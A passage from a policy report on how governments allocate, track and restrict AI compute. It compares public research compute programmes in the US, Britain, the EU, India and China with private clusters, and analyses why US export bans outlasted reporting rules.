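The diffusion framework would have allocated compute by limiting what countries could buy. A government can also allocate compute by paying for chips or computing time and deciding who may use them. The United States, Britain, the European Union, India and China all had such programmes by 2025. They gave thousands of researchers and small companies access to AI chips, but in amounts that are tiny compared with what the largest private developers own.

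### The American research pilot

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began in January 2024 as a two-year pilot led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research. Executive Order 14110, which also created the reporting duties for large models and clusters, required NSF to launch the pilot. NAIRR continued after the order was revoked, and NSF now describes it as consistent with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

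Federal agencies contribute time on existing supercomputers to NAIRR, and companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI contribute cloud credits, models and other help. NAIRR has no large machine of its own, so its capacity depends on what these partners offer. Researchers and teachers based in the United States apply with a project. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes a monthly cycle for awarding time.

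By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. That month NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations centre. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the money pays for coordination and management but not for research or new hardware. In January 2023 a federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years, mostly for computing and data resources. The government has therefore continued the programme without buying the machines the task force had in mind.

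GovExec (2026) reports that NAIRR is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure, but no statute guarantees this. MeriTalk reports that a group of senators reintroduced a bill earlier in 2026 to establish NAIRR in law.

### Britain's AI Research Resource

The British government paid for its own machines. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips in Isambard-AI at Bristol and 1,024 Intel processors in Dawn at Cambridge. A GH200 combines a general-purpose processor with a graphics processor from the H100's generation, so it counts as about one H100 for AI training. The government has committed over £350 million to the two machines by 2030. It has promised another £1 billion to expand national compute twenty-fold in five years, according to *AIRR compute opportunity*.

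The largest recent competition was the *AI open access call* (2026), which closed in July. It offered up to 8 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour) on Isambard-AI, roughly a sixth of the about 48 million the machine can supply in a year. Researchers and developers from universities, companies and public bodies in Britain could apply for between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours.

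Applicants review one another's proposals. Each receives up to five from a separate pool, and anyone who misses the review deadline is disqualified. UK Research and Innovation, the public funding agency, then sorts the applications into three tiers. The top tier gets computing time first, and a partial lottery chooses among the middle tier until the hours run out. A lottery is a sensible way to choose between proposals that reviewers cannot reliably rank, but it means the government does not choose those projects for what they would achieve.

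Companies must fund a share of the project themselves. For a small firm, the donated compute can make up at most 70 per cent of the costs of a feasibility study, or 45 per cent for work closer to a product. The government can also pause anyone's access to make room for high-priority projects or urgent national needs, a power it does not have over a private cloud.

### Europe's AI factories

The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). An AI factory is a centre built around one of these supercomputers, with staff who help companies and researchers use it for AI. By June 2026 there were 19 in 16 countries, with a total investment of €2.6 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026). In an earlier presentation, EuroHPC JU counted 30,324 graphics processors in operation across its machines and another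 27,104 GH200s on the way. Most of these GH200s were for JUPITER, in Germany, which is now running and has about 24,000.

Start-ups and small companies use the AI factories for free. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* describes three routes for industry. The "playground" gives beginners access within two working days, on a first-come, first-served basis. The "fast lane" provides up to 50,000 GPU hours over three months, according to Bayern Innovativ, a Bavarian innovation agency. The third route is for larger projects, which can run for up to a year. Scientists apply through separate, peer-reviewed calls.

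### The planned gigafactories

The gigafactories are supposed to be much larger, and private companies would own most of them. In July 2026, EuroHPC JU opened a call for tenders for up to seven sites. The sizes below come from Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), and the budgets come from Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026).

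| | Medium-scale sites | Large-scale sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Chips at full size | At least 75,000 each | At least 100,000 each |
| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100m | Up to €200m |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400m | Up to €800m |

The EU would contribute €5 billion and member states would match it, bringing the public total to €10 billion. Only the first phase, with €1 billion from the EU, has secure funding. The EU's other €4 billion depends on its budget that starts in 2028.

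Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU and member states promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than pay for its construction. This promise helps the owners raise private capital. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. With an equal national contribution, public purchases would cover about a third of that cost.

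Its share of the computing time could be smaller than that, depending on the price. If a GPU hour cost €2, the full €10 billion would buy 5 billion hours:

5,000,000,000 ÷ (5 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ 114,000 chips running non-stop for five years

The seven sites would have at least 600,000 chips, so governments would control less than a fifth of the capacity. The operators would sell the rest, and their early customers could include the large American cloud companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. Member states would decide how to distribute their share, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*.

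The American export controls also affect these plans. According to the June briefing, operators that buy American chips would have to comply with any American restrictions on their use. European governments could choose which start-ups get time on the machines, but only from among those the American restrictions allow.

Tenders for the AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November 2026. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that Brussels had received no bids and had moved the deadline to 3 December. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since companies often submit large tenders at the last moment and an earlier, informal call had attracted 77 proposals. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the deadline for medium-scale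 sites moved again in November, to 4 February 2027, because some governments had not finished their budget procedures. Operators have up to 18 months after signing to start work, so the first medium-scale site may not open until late 2028.

### India's subsidised chips

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 10,370 crore rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years, some 44 per cent of it for compute. The government invites private cloud companies to offer capacity at agreed prices and mostly does not own the chips itself. It pays up to 40 per cent of the bill for approved users, who include start-ups, universities, students and public bodies. By the end of 2025 the scheme offered about 38,000 chips of various makes, at an average price to users of less than a dollar an hour. In February 2026 the government said it would add 20,000 more.

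India has made much larger single awards than Britain, because one aim of the mission is to produce Indian language models. In April 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build one and allotted it 4,096 H100s for six months. The table expresses that award and the European limits as numbers of chips running continuously. The limits for the smaller British routes are from Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*.

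| Route | GPU hours | Period | Chips running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway, maximum | 10,000 | 3 months | 5 |
| UK Rapid Access, maximum | 20,000 | 3 months | 9 |
| EU fast lane, maximum | 50,000 | 3 months | 23 |
| UK open access, maximum | 1,400,000 | 6 months | 320 |
| India, award to Sarvam | About 17,900,000 | 6 months | 4,096 |

At 40 per cent of peak speed, the largest British award could provide about 2 × 10^24 operations for training a model, or three-fifths of what DeepSeek used for V3. Sarvam's chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. An award the size of Sarvam's lets a company attempt a large model of its own, while most of the British and European awards suit academic experiments, training small models and adapting existing ones.

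### China's vouchers and computing network

China's central government has tried to influence where data centres go, while cities have helped companies pay to use them. In February 2022 the central government approved "East Data, West Computing", a plan for eight computing hubs connected in a national network. The plan directs new data centres towards inland provinces, where land and electricity are cheap, to serve the richer cities on the coast.

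City governments issue compute vouchers, which companies can use to pay part of the cost of renting chips. According to press reports in early 2024, at least 17 cities had promised vouchers, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000 each. At $2 an hour per chip, $280,000 would rent about 64 H100s for three months. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of vouchers in July 2025. Companies choose their own projects, so the city mainly decides which kinds of firm get help. These are usually small firms that the biggest cloud customers would outbid.

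The building programme produced a good deal of waste. By 2025 many data centres backed by local governments were reportedly running at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. Some had chips that were too old or poorly connected to be of much use for training large models. Officials responded with a plan to link public data centres by 2028 in a common network for selling spare capacity. The network may help with small jobs, but scattered chips cannot easily work together on one large training run.

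Beijing also influences what private companies use. In late 2025 it reportedly told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and in 2026 it held back most imports of the H200. Those decisions probably affected how compute was divided among Chinese developers more than the vouchers did.

### One public machine and one private cluster

JUPITER is the largest single machine in these programmes with an available chip count. It has about 24,000 GH200s, equivalent to about 24,000 H100s.

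For comparison, the AI developer xAI began operating a data centre called Colossus 2, in Memphis, in early 2026. Elon Musk, who founded the company, had put the first batch of chips there at 550,000 of Nvidia's GB200s and GB300s. Each performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 2.5 times as many as an H100:

550,000 × 2.5 ≈ 1.4 million H100-equivalents

1,400,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 58

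The private cluster is therefore nearly 60 times as large as the public machine. Musk's figure was a plan, and xAI may have installed fewer chips at first. But in 2025 the company's first Memphis data centre already had about 200,000 chips, eight times as many as JUPITER. The United States government has bigger computers than JUPITER at its national laboratories. El Capitan, at Livermore, has about 44,000 processors that each roughly match an H100, but it is used mainly for nuclear weapons research.

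Even combined, the programmes that can be counted are small. EuroHPC's operating and planned processors, Britain's two machines and India's 38,000 subsidised chips total about 102,000. If all of them were as fast as an H100, which many of the older European ones are not, they would equal about 7 per cent of Colossus 2. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies a world stock of some 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so these programmes allocated less than half of one per cent of it. The total excludes NAIRR and China, for which there are no comparable counts. China's state-backed data centres could raise it considerably, but many of their chips were slow or idle.

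### What the awards were for

NAIRR mainly aims to give researchers access to computing. Universities cannot match the prices that AI companies pay for chips, and NSF wants to support work that is too early or too risky to attract commercial money. Britain has moved from general access towards particular fields, and its 2026 call favours AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. The European and Indian programmes put more weight on domestic companies, and the European Commission's *AI Gigafactories* page lists attracting private investment as an aim.

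AI safety has played a small part in how these programmes allocate compute. NAIRR's first call favoured research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and Britain gave its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) priority access to public compute. Britain's 2026 open call does not list AI safety as a priority area, although a safety project might qualify as research on new algorithms. Applicants to that call must explain how they will handle ethical issues.

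The published totals mainly measure how much the machines were used, rather than what their users achieved. NSF counts projects and students. EuroHPC JU had awarded about 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects since December 2021, an average of some 62,000 hours each, where a node is one server that may contain several chips. That figure covers all supercomputing, including climate models and physics simulations, so it does not show how much went to AI. The totals also do not show how many projects would have gone ahead anyway on rented chips, which one would need to know to judge whether the programmes changed anything.

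### Allocation or industrial policy?

Public supercomputers are a standard example of allocation in the 2024 scheme, and these programmes clearly fit the definition because officials decide who receives compute, how much, and sometimes for what. A biologist given 300 chips for six months can do work that the market would not have paid for. The awards also favour some kinds of AI over others, which is close to the idea of advancing beneficial technologies first.

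On a sceptical reading, governments are subsidising national champions and data centres and calling it access. There is a lot of evidence for this in Europe, where the gigafactory tender scores bids partly on European competitiveness and strategic autonomy. Open Future adds that building very large sites ahead of demand steers European AI towards projects that need them. On this view, public money increases the total supply of compute and leaves Microsoft, Google and xAI free to buy as much as before.

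The two readings are compatible, because industrial policy describes why a programme exists and allocation describes what it does. A subsidy for a favoured start-up allocates compute whether the motive is science or national pride. But the sceptics are right about the limits. Outside China, none of these programmes restricts how much compute a company can buy for itself. The terms that EuroHPC JU outlined in June for the gigafactories would place conditions on privately owned chips. Operators could not transfer their chips without its agreement, and would need its approval before serving users from high-risk countries. But those terms would bind only companies that chose to build a gigafactory. Public programmes can speed up work that officials like, such as medical research, but they can do almost nothing to slow down work elsewhere that worries officials.

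Governments could give researchers money instead of machine time. Economists often prefer cash grants because recipients know best what to buy. A researcher with cash could rent chips from the cheapest company, or hire a programmer if that was more useful. But a public body can buy computing time in bulk, and receiving time instead of cash protects researchers if prices rise. Owning the machine also gives a government more control over its use. Britain can interrupt other users of Isambard-AI in an emergency, while India would have to negotiate with its private suppliers unless their contracts already allowed this.

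## Which functions were built and which were neglected

Whether governments mainly built allocation or enforcement depends on how one counts. Allocation had the most measures and the most public money, while enforcement had the most legal force and probably affected the most compute. Visibility came first on none of these counts, and American officials got much of their information about compute from licence applications.

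### Twenty measures side by side

The table has one row for each main scheme that governments proposed, adopted or started from 2022 to 2025. Later changes count as part of the original scheme, so the licence rules of January and November 2026 fall under the American export bans. The table excludes bills that Congress has not passed. For a grant or subsidy, the "binding" date is when the programme began.

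| Measure | Main function | Secondary function | Legal form | Proposed | Binding | Ended | Who had to obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export bans on chips and equipment | Enforcement | Allocation | BIS rules | No draft | Oct 2022 | In force | Exporters, including many foreign ones |
| Japanese and Dutch equipment licences | Enforcement | Allocation | National rules | 2023 | Jul and Sep 2023 | In force | Toolmakers |
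| US foundry rule | Enforcement | Visibility | BIS rule | No draft | Jan 2025 | In force | Foundries and chip packagers |
| Chinese order to use only domestic chips | Enforcement | Allocation | Unpublished instruction | – | Late 2025 | Apparently in force | State-funded data centres |
| US survey of AI developers | Visibility | None | Executive order and survey | Oct 2023 | Jan 2024 | Jan 2025 | Companies BIS selected |
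| US quarterly reports | Visibility | None | Proposed rule | Sep 2024 | Never | Dormant | Nobody |
| US cloud customer checks | Visibility | Enforcement | Proposed rule | Jan 2024 | Never | Dormant | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Visibility | None | EU regulation | 2021 | Aug 2025 | In force | Model developers |
| EU data centre energy reports | Visibility | None | EU directive | 2021 | Sep 2024 | In force | Data centre operators |
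| California SB 53 | Visibility | None | State law | 2025 | Jan 2026 | In force | Frontier developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Visibility | None | State law | 2025 | Jan 2027 | Not yet begun | Frontier developers |
| US diffusion framework | Allocation | Visibility, enforcement | Interim final rule | No draft | Jan 2025, on paper | Nov 2026 | Nobody in practice |
| US data centre authorisation | Allocation | Visibility | BIS rule | – | 2024 | Unclear | Operators that apply |
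| Gulf chip approvals | Allocation | Visibility | Deals and licences | May 2025 | Nov 2025 | In force | G42 and Humain |
| American AI Exports Program | Allocation | None | Executive order | Jul 2025 | Apr 2026 | In force | Companies that apply |
| US research pilot (NAIRR) | Allocation | None | Public programme | 2023 | Jan 2024 | In force | Researchers who apply |
| British AI Research Resource | Allocation | None | Public programme | 2023 | By 2025 | In force | Users who apply |
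| EU AI factories | Allocation | None | Public programme | 2024 | By 2025 | In force | Users who apply |
| IndiaAI Mission | Allocation | None | Cabinet decision | – | Mar 2024 | In force | Users who apply |
| China's data centre plan and vouchers | Allocation | None | Central plan, city subsidies | – | Feb 2022 | In force | Local governments, voucher users |

Two of the rows are borderline. The EU designed its energy reports to save electricity rather than to govern AI. The data centre authorisation, which the Bureau of Industry and Security created in 2024 to speed exports to trusted operators, relaxes a ban, but it fits under allocation because approved operators get chips more easily than others. Removing both rows would not change the order of the functions.

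### Four counts

Allocation has nine measures, visibility seven and enforcement four. Enforcement would also have seven if the October 2023 rule, the December 2024 package and the April 2025 restriction on the H20 each had a row. Allocation was already ahead in February 2024, when Sastry and colleagues gave four examples of governments using compute. Building domestic capacity and subsidising access to it were both forms of allocation. The other two examples were the export bans and the reporting duty in the 2023 US order, which has since lapsed.

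A simple tally gives a research grant the same weight as a ban, so it also matters which measures are compulsory. Every allocation measure that now determines who gets compute applies only to people who asked for chips, money or computing time. The diffusion framework would have been the exception, but the Bureau of Industry and Security says it "has never been enforced". All four enforcement measures and three of the visibility measures are compulsory and in force.

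Enforcement measures have also been in force the longest, at least in the United States. The export bans have lasted 50 months and the research pilot 35, while the executive order behind the survey of developers remained in force for only about 12 months after BIS sent out the survey. The diffusion framework was in the regulations for 22 months, but companies never had to comply with its quotas. Allocation comes first if other countries are included, because China's data centre plan is eight months older than the American bans. The longest-running visibility measure is the EU's energy reporting, at 27 months.

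Governments have committed the most public money to allocation. The EU's AI factories (€2.6 billion), Britain's two machines (£350 million) and the computing part of India's mission (about $550 million) come to roughly $4 billion, though some of it will not be fully spent until 2030. Even at its 2026 budget of $235 million a year, BIS would have received $940 million over the four fiscal years since October 2022, and it spends much of its budget on goods other than chips. The allocation total excludes subsidies for chip factories, which Sastry and colleagues put at $50 billion each for the United States and the EU, because they add to the supply of chips without deciding who may use them.

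Public budgets understate the cost of enforcement, however, because companies bear most of it. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge after the H20 restriction was larger than the $4 billion for public computing. Visibility has no comparable total, but it probably cost little. BIS estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that its quarterly reports would take 5,000 hours a year, which is about two and a half full-time jobs.

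It is harder to measure how much compute each function affected. The public programmes that can be counted have about 102,000 chips, including some that EuroHPC has only planned. The Gulf approvals allow for the equivalent of another 266,000 H100s. The total of 368,000 is about 1.7 per cent of the world stock implied by Epoch's smuggling estimate. Nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the bans, but the bans probably affected more compute than the public programmes and the Gulf approvals combined. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 9 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the bans would have had the larger effect if that share would otherwise have been 11 per cent.

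Visibility measures transferred only information. Outsiders cannot tell how much information was transferred, because they cannot see the answers to BIS's survey or the compute figures that developers give the EU.

### Counting the export bans as allocation

The finding on enforcement depends heavily on counting export bans as enforcement. The next table shows the results when the American, Japanese and Dutch bans, and the foundry rule that supports them, are counted as allocation instead. Each cell gives the original result, then the new one.

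| | Enforcement | Allocation | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of measures | 4 → 1 | 9 → 12 | 7 → 7 |
| Compulsory and in force | 4 → 1 | 0 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Longest time in force, United States | 50 months → none | 35 → 50 months | 12 months |
| Longest time in force, all countries | 50 → about 13 months | 58 months | 27 months |
| Public money | Under $1bn → unknown | About $4bn → up to $5bn | Unknown |
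| Compute affected | Probably the most → unknown | 368,000 H100s → probably the most | None directly |

Allocation now leads or ties on every count that has a figure, and only one unpublished Chinese order remains under enforcement. Whether governments "mostly enforced" therefore depends partly on how one labels a ban.

The result for visibility is more robust. Visibility rises to second place in some rows, but only because those rows count fewer enforcement measures. Three of the seven visibility measures had not bound anyone by December 2026, and the only compulsory federal one in the United States ended after a year.

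Relabelling the bans also does not make them AI safety rules, because they depend mainly on where a buyer is based and who owns it. A careful Chinese developer faces the same restriction as a reckless one.

### What no government built

The 2024 scheme included twelve example ideas, four for each function, which make a useful checklist. A "no" in the table means there is no public sign that a government has used the idea. Unpublished systems may exist, especially in China.

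| Idea | Function | In use by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating AI capabilities from public data on compute | Visibility | By researchers; official use unclear |
| Reports on training compute from developers and cloud companies | Visibility | Partly: developers in the EU |
| International chip registry | Visibility | No |
| Monitoring workloads while protecting privacy | Visibility | No |
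| Favouring beneficial kinds of AI | Allocation | Partly, in public programmes |
| Redistributing compute within or between countries | Allocation | Yes |
| Changing the overall pace of AI | Allocation | No |
| A joint international AI megaproject | Allocation | No |
| Limiting cluster size through chip networking | Enforcement | No |
| Restricting chips remotely through their hardware | Enforcement | No |
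| Requiring several parties to approve risky training | Enforcement | No |
| Enforcing norms digitally | Enforcement | No |

Governments have adopted none of the four enforcement ideas. The closest they came was probably the October 2022 limit on link speeds, which BIS dropped a year later. "Neglected" is a harsh word for the ideas that depend on new chip technology, since Sastry and colleagues warned that some of their proposals still needed fundamental research. The word is fairer for a list of large clusters, which officials could compile with a questionnaire.

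A standing inventory of large clusters was one of the neglected functions. The United States asked about clusters once, in January 2024. Sastry and colleagues report that before the 2023 order, the government typically learned of a new advanced model only when the company announced it. The EU's energy database covers sites large enough for a frontier cluster but does not record their AI chips, and neither California nor New York asks about clusters. The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies is unlikely to have filled the gap. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

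China may be closest to having an inventory. Its planned network for selling spare capacity would need a list of the public machines on offer. The list would not necessarily cover private clusters, and it might not show what customers run.

**A register of chips.** No government in the set appears to track who owns each advanced chip from sale to disposal. The Chip Security Act would partly do this for American exports if Congress passed it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported chips. One option for the mechanism is "periodic on-site audits or inventories".

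Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, argues for random or short-notice inspections because owners could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled audit. That is a reasonable point about smuggling, but surprise visits abroad would often need the host government's help. Even regular inventories would not cover chips that never leave the United States.

No government is known to make a developer's supply of chips depend on how safely it builds models, though some public programmes have favoured safety research. The conditions on the Gulf approvals concern security and reporting, and those on H200 sales mostly concern American supply and unauthorised users.

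The Trump administration considered a broader allocation rule. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that in March Commerce withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, says approvals would have depended on several factors, including agreements between governments and the amount of compute the buyer wanted. Neither of those factors concerns the safety of the buyer's models.

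No measure in the set would stop a domestic company from renting more chips because it had broken a safety rule, though this would perhaps be the most straightforward use of compute for enforcement. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but the same provisions do not let it take away the developer's chips. The US Entity List withholds chips from particular organisations, but as a tool of export control. The proposed American cloud rule would have let the Commerce Department bar foreign customers for hacking, but not for careless training.

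### Visibility as a by-product of licensing

American officials learned some things about compute without a general reporting law, because companies had to supply information to get a licence. Under BIS's January 2026 policy on H200-class chips, for example, an applicant must list remote users, state how many units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States, and give technical details such as peak power consumption.

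BIS can thus learn the total American sales of a chip, which no domestic rule requires companies to report. But it learns this only for chips that a company wants to sell to China and that are weak enough to qualify, which excludes most of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The totals also do not show who bought the chips or where they are.

A strict ban produces less information than a looser one because companies do not apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse. For this reason, BIS expected about 100 more applications a year under case-by-case review. It estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours a year, or 17 minutes per application, which is hard to believe for a form that requires supply data and lists of users. But even ten times that amount would be small compared with BIS's estimate for the quarterly reports.

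Under the November 2026 rule, the government gathers more information in the same way, through licence applications from foreign data centres and foundries. BIS says the foundry changes give the government "critical oversight" of certain foreign chip designers.

Several large parts of the market remain outside this system:

- clusters that American companies build at home, such as xAI's in Memphis
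- most chips in allied countries, where exporters generally need no licence
- foreign data centres that stay below the 12,000,000 TPP limit for Chinese customers
- what most customers do with the chips they rent

Cloud companies know more than the government does about some of their customers. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) points out that the proposed identity checks would have added to existing sanctions and export control requirements. Providers therefore already had legal reasons to screen some customers, but no general duty to send the government what they found.

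Governments also tend to lose the information they collect through licensing when they lift the restriction. When the Trump administration dropped the diffusion framework's quotas, it also gave up the twice-yearly chip counts that approved data centres would have filed. It could have kept those counts if a separate rule had required them.

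## Why policy leaned toward enforcement

The American restrictions on China have lasted for more than four years, while the federal reporting duties and the country quotas never took hold. At least six explanations are plausible. Export control law lets BIS act at once, and the government gave most of the work to an export control agency. Officials mainly wanted a lead over China, and chips may be easier to withhold than to track. Much of the burden of the bans fell on foreigners, and several of the measures that failed came late in President Biden's term.

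Six of BIS's measures allow a rough comparison:

| Measure | Took effect without prior comment? | Time left in Biden's term | Who bore most of the cost | Aimed mainly at China? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 bans | Yes | 27 months | Chinese buyers, chip companies, toolmakers | Yes | In force, partly loosened |
| December 2024 package | Yes | 7 weeks | Chinese buyers, memory makers, toolmakers | Yes | In force |
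| Foundry rule | Yes | Under a week | Foundries and chip designers | Yes | In force, tightened |
| Diffusion framework | Yes | A week | Capped countries, cloud companies, Nvidia | Partly | Removed |
| Quarterly reports | No | 4 months | American developers | No | Dormant |
| Cloud customer checks | No | 12 months | American cloud companies | Partly | Dormant |

Neither late timing nor the power to skip public comment determined on its own whether a measure lasted. The measures that lasted were aimed mainly at China, but they also burdened allies and American developers relatively little, so the table cannot show whether the target or the light burden explains why they lasted.

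### A law built for quick restrictions

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president permanent authority to control exports for national security and foreign policy reasons. Under sections 4812 and 4813 of title 50 of the US Code, the Commerce Department can require licences and keep lists of restricted goods and buyers. Earlier presidents had a weaker basis for these controls. The previous export act of 1979 had continued under emergency powers until Congress repealed most of it in 2018, according to a note in *OFAC IEEPA ECRA*, a compilation of sanctions and export laws.

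Section 4821 exempts export regulations from the usual steps of notice, comment and delay, and from sections 701 to 706 of title 5, which companies usually rely on to challenge a regulation in court. The exceptions concern penalties. The president must tell two congressional committees in advance about any change to the export regulations and explain the reasons, but section 4821 gives the committees no veto.

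The 1979 act contained a similar exemption, but Congress added that agencies should publish draft export rules for comment "to the extent practicable", according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*. Section 4821 has no such clause, so BIS is under less pressure than its predecessors to consult first.

The reporting and cloud proposals rested on other laws. The Defense Production Act, which supported the quarterly reports, generally requires at least 30 days of public comment on a regulation, though an agency can issue a temporary one sooner if the need is urgent. The cloud proposal relied on emergency economic powers, which the Treasury Department routinely uses to issue sanctions rules without seeking comments first. Commerce still sought comments on the cloud rule because Trump's 2021 order and Biden's 2023 order both told it to propose regulations, so the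 delay was partly the presidents' choice.

BIS could also collect information quickly when it wanted to. It sent developers a mandatory survey less than three months after Biden's order, without writing a rule. It could probably have repeated the survey every quarter while it worked on a permanent version.

The exemption makes controls just as easy to loosen. BIS relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026 through a final rule, without first publishing a draft, and it used a press release to end enforcement of the country quotas. The law therefore explains how BIS could impose bans within days or weeks, but not why the bans lasted. The clearest counterexample is the diffusion framework, which did not last even though BIS issued it under the same act and by the same procedure.

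### A lead over China

Three weeks before the October 2022 rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave the best-known account of what the controls were for. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he said the United States had to reconsider its old aim of keeping a "relative" advantage in certain technologies, which had meant trying to stay a couple of generations ahead. For advanced logic and memory chips, he wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

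CSIS's *Seismic Shift*, which quotes Sullivan's speech, concluded that officials intended the October rule to "dramatically slow, if not freeze" China's development of the technology. Kevin Wolf, who had run export controls at Commerce, called the speech "a transformational document" in an interview for ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. Ambrose (2022), of the American Institute of Physics, described Sullivan as an architect of the new controls.

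The speech partly justified a decision the government had already begun to carry out. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* reports that the first restrictions on Nvidia's and AMD's sales had become public on 1 September, about two weeks earlier. Restrictions were one part of a larger strategy. In a discussion transcribed by Brookings (2022), the White House official Tarun Chhabra said that Sullivan had set out four pillars, the first being investment in American science and technology.

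Later statements still cited the rivalry with China but described a different method. The Biden White House defended the diffusion framework by saying that the world's AI should run on "American rails" and that frontier training should stay in the United States. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that when the Trump administration dropped the framework, it also prepared to warn companies about letting American chips train Chinese models. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security said its remote-access rule would make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models, citing the dangers of weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

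The measures that survived fit the aim of holding back China. A government with that aim has a strong reason to keep the foundry rule and a weaker one to limit what Poland can buy. It has no particular reason to ask American developers how they test their models, which helps explain why the Trump administration dropped the reporting duty.

But the aim of having the largest possible lead should have led the government to build more visibility than it did. Smuggling was a good reason to track exported chips, yet neither Biden nor Trump set up a register of them.

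Officials also came to see both banning and allowing chip sales to China as ways to keep the US lead. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang largely convinced Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling China weaker chips was good for national security. Huang argued that sales would discourage China from developing alternatives and keep it dependent on American suppliers. If the same aim can justify either policy, it explains why officials focused on China but not how strict they were.

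### Withholding chips and keeping track of them

Sastry and colleagues describe compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". According to the legal note *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (Cambridge University Press), all high-end chips had some connection to the United States in 2022 and China could not make equivalents, so American officials could hope to deny China the chips altogether.

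Of the three properties, only excludability favours enforcement in particular. If governments can easily detect and count chips, visibility should also be feasible.

The difficulty of controlling chips depends on the stage at which a government intervenes. BIS can stop most first sales by instructing a few large companies that have a lot to lose. Following the same chips through resellers, data centres and rental contracts would involve many more companies, some of them outside American jurisdiction. Feasibility is therefore a good explanation for why there is no international chip registry or any system for checking what customers run. It also explains why the bans worked better against Nvidia's legal sales than against smuggling.

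Administrative difficulty does not explain why there is no list of large American clusters. BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed its thresholds, and it already knew how to send them a questionnaire. The bans were harder to run because they needed repeated revisions and allies' cooperation.

### Who bore the cost

People who could lobby Washington had more reason to oppose the measures that failed. The reporting duties would have fallen on American developers, and the quotas on allies and American cloud companies. Enforcement hurt Chinese buyers, who had little influence over American policy, and foreign companies that lost sales and had to work through their own governments.

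The quotas fit this explanation best. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS stopped enforcing them amid protests from American industry and allied governments. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* predicted that any replacement would have to reconcile chipmakers' wish to sell to Malaysia and India with the risk of chips reaching China. The November 2026 rule did this largely by exempting American companies from the licence it requires for Malaysia.

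The amount of money at stake is a poor guide to the other cases. BIS estimated that quarterly reporting would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. At $200 an hour, that comes to:

5,000 × $200 = $1 million

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the April 2025 restriction on the H20, 4,500 times the cost of the reports. If the government had set policy only by the cost to American companies, it would have dropped the chip bans long before it dropped the reports. It kept the bans in 2022 despite weeks of criticism that Chinese chip designers would gain the revenue Nvidia and AMD lost, and with it the scale they needed to compete.

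There is also little sign that objections from developers defeated the reporting rule. The comment letters were mixed. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that compute thresholds might miss capable models while burdening open-source projects. Other groups wanted the reports to go further. Trump revoked the underlying order along with many others.

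California imposed a duty on AI developers even though several of the largest have their headquarters there, so the duty falls heavily on local companies. That burden may have weakened the law, whose maximum penalties are fairly low.

Nvidia's lobbying seems to have become more effective over time. Caputo and Curi write that the company pushed hard for permission to sell the H200, which the administration eventually granted. The cost to Nvidia, a single large seller, did not stop the original bans but probably helped to loosen them three years later.

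### An export agency's tools

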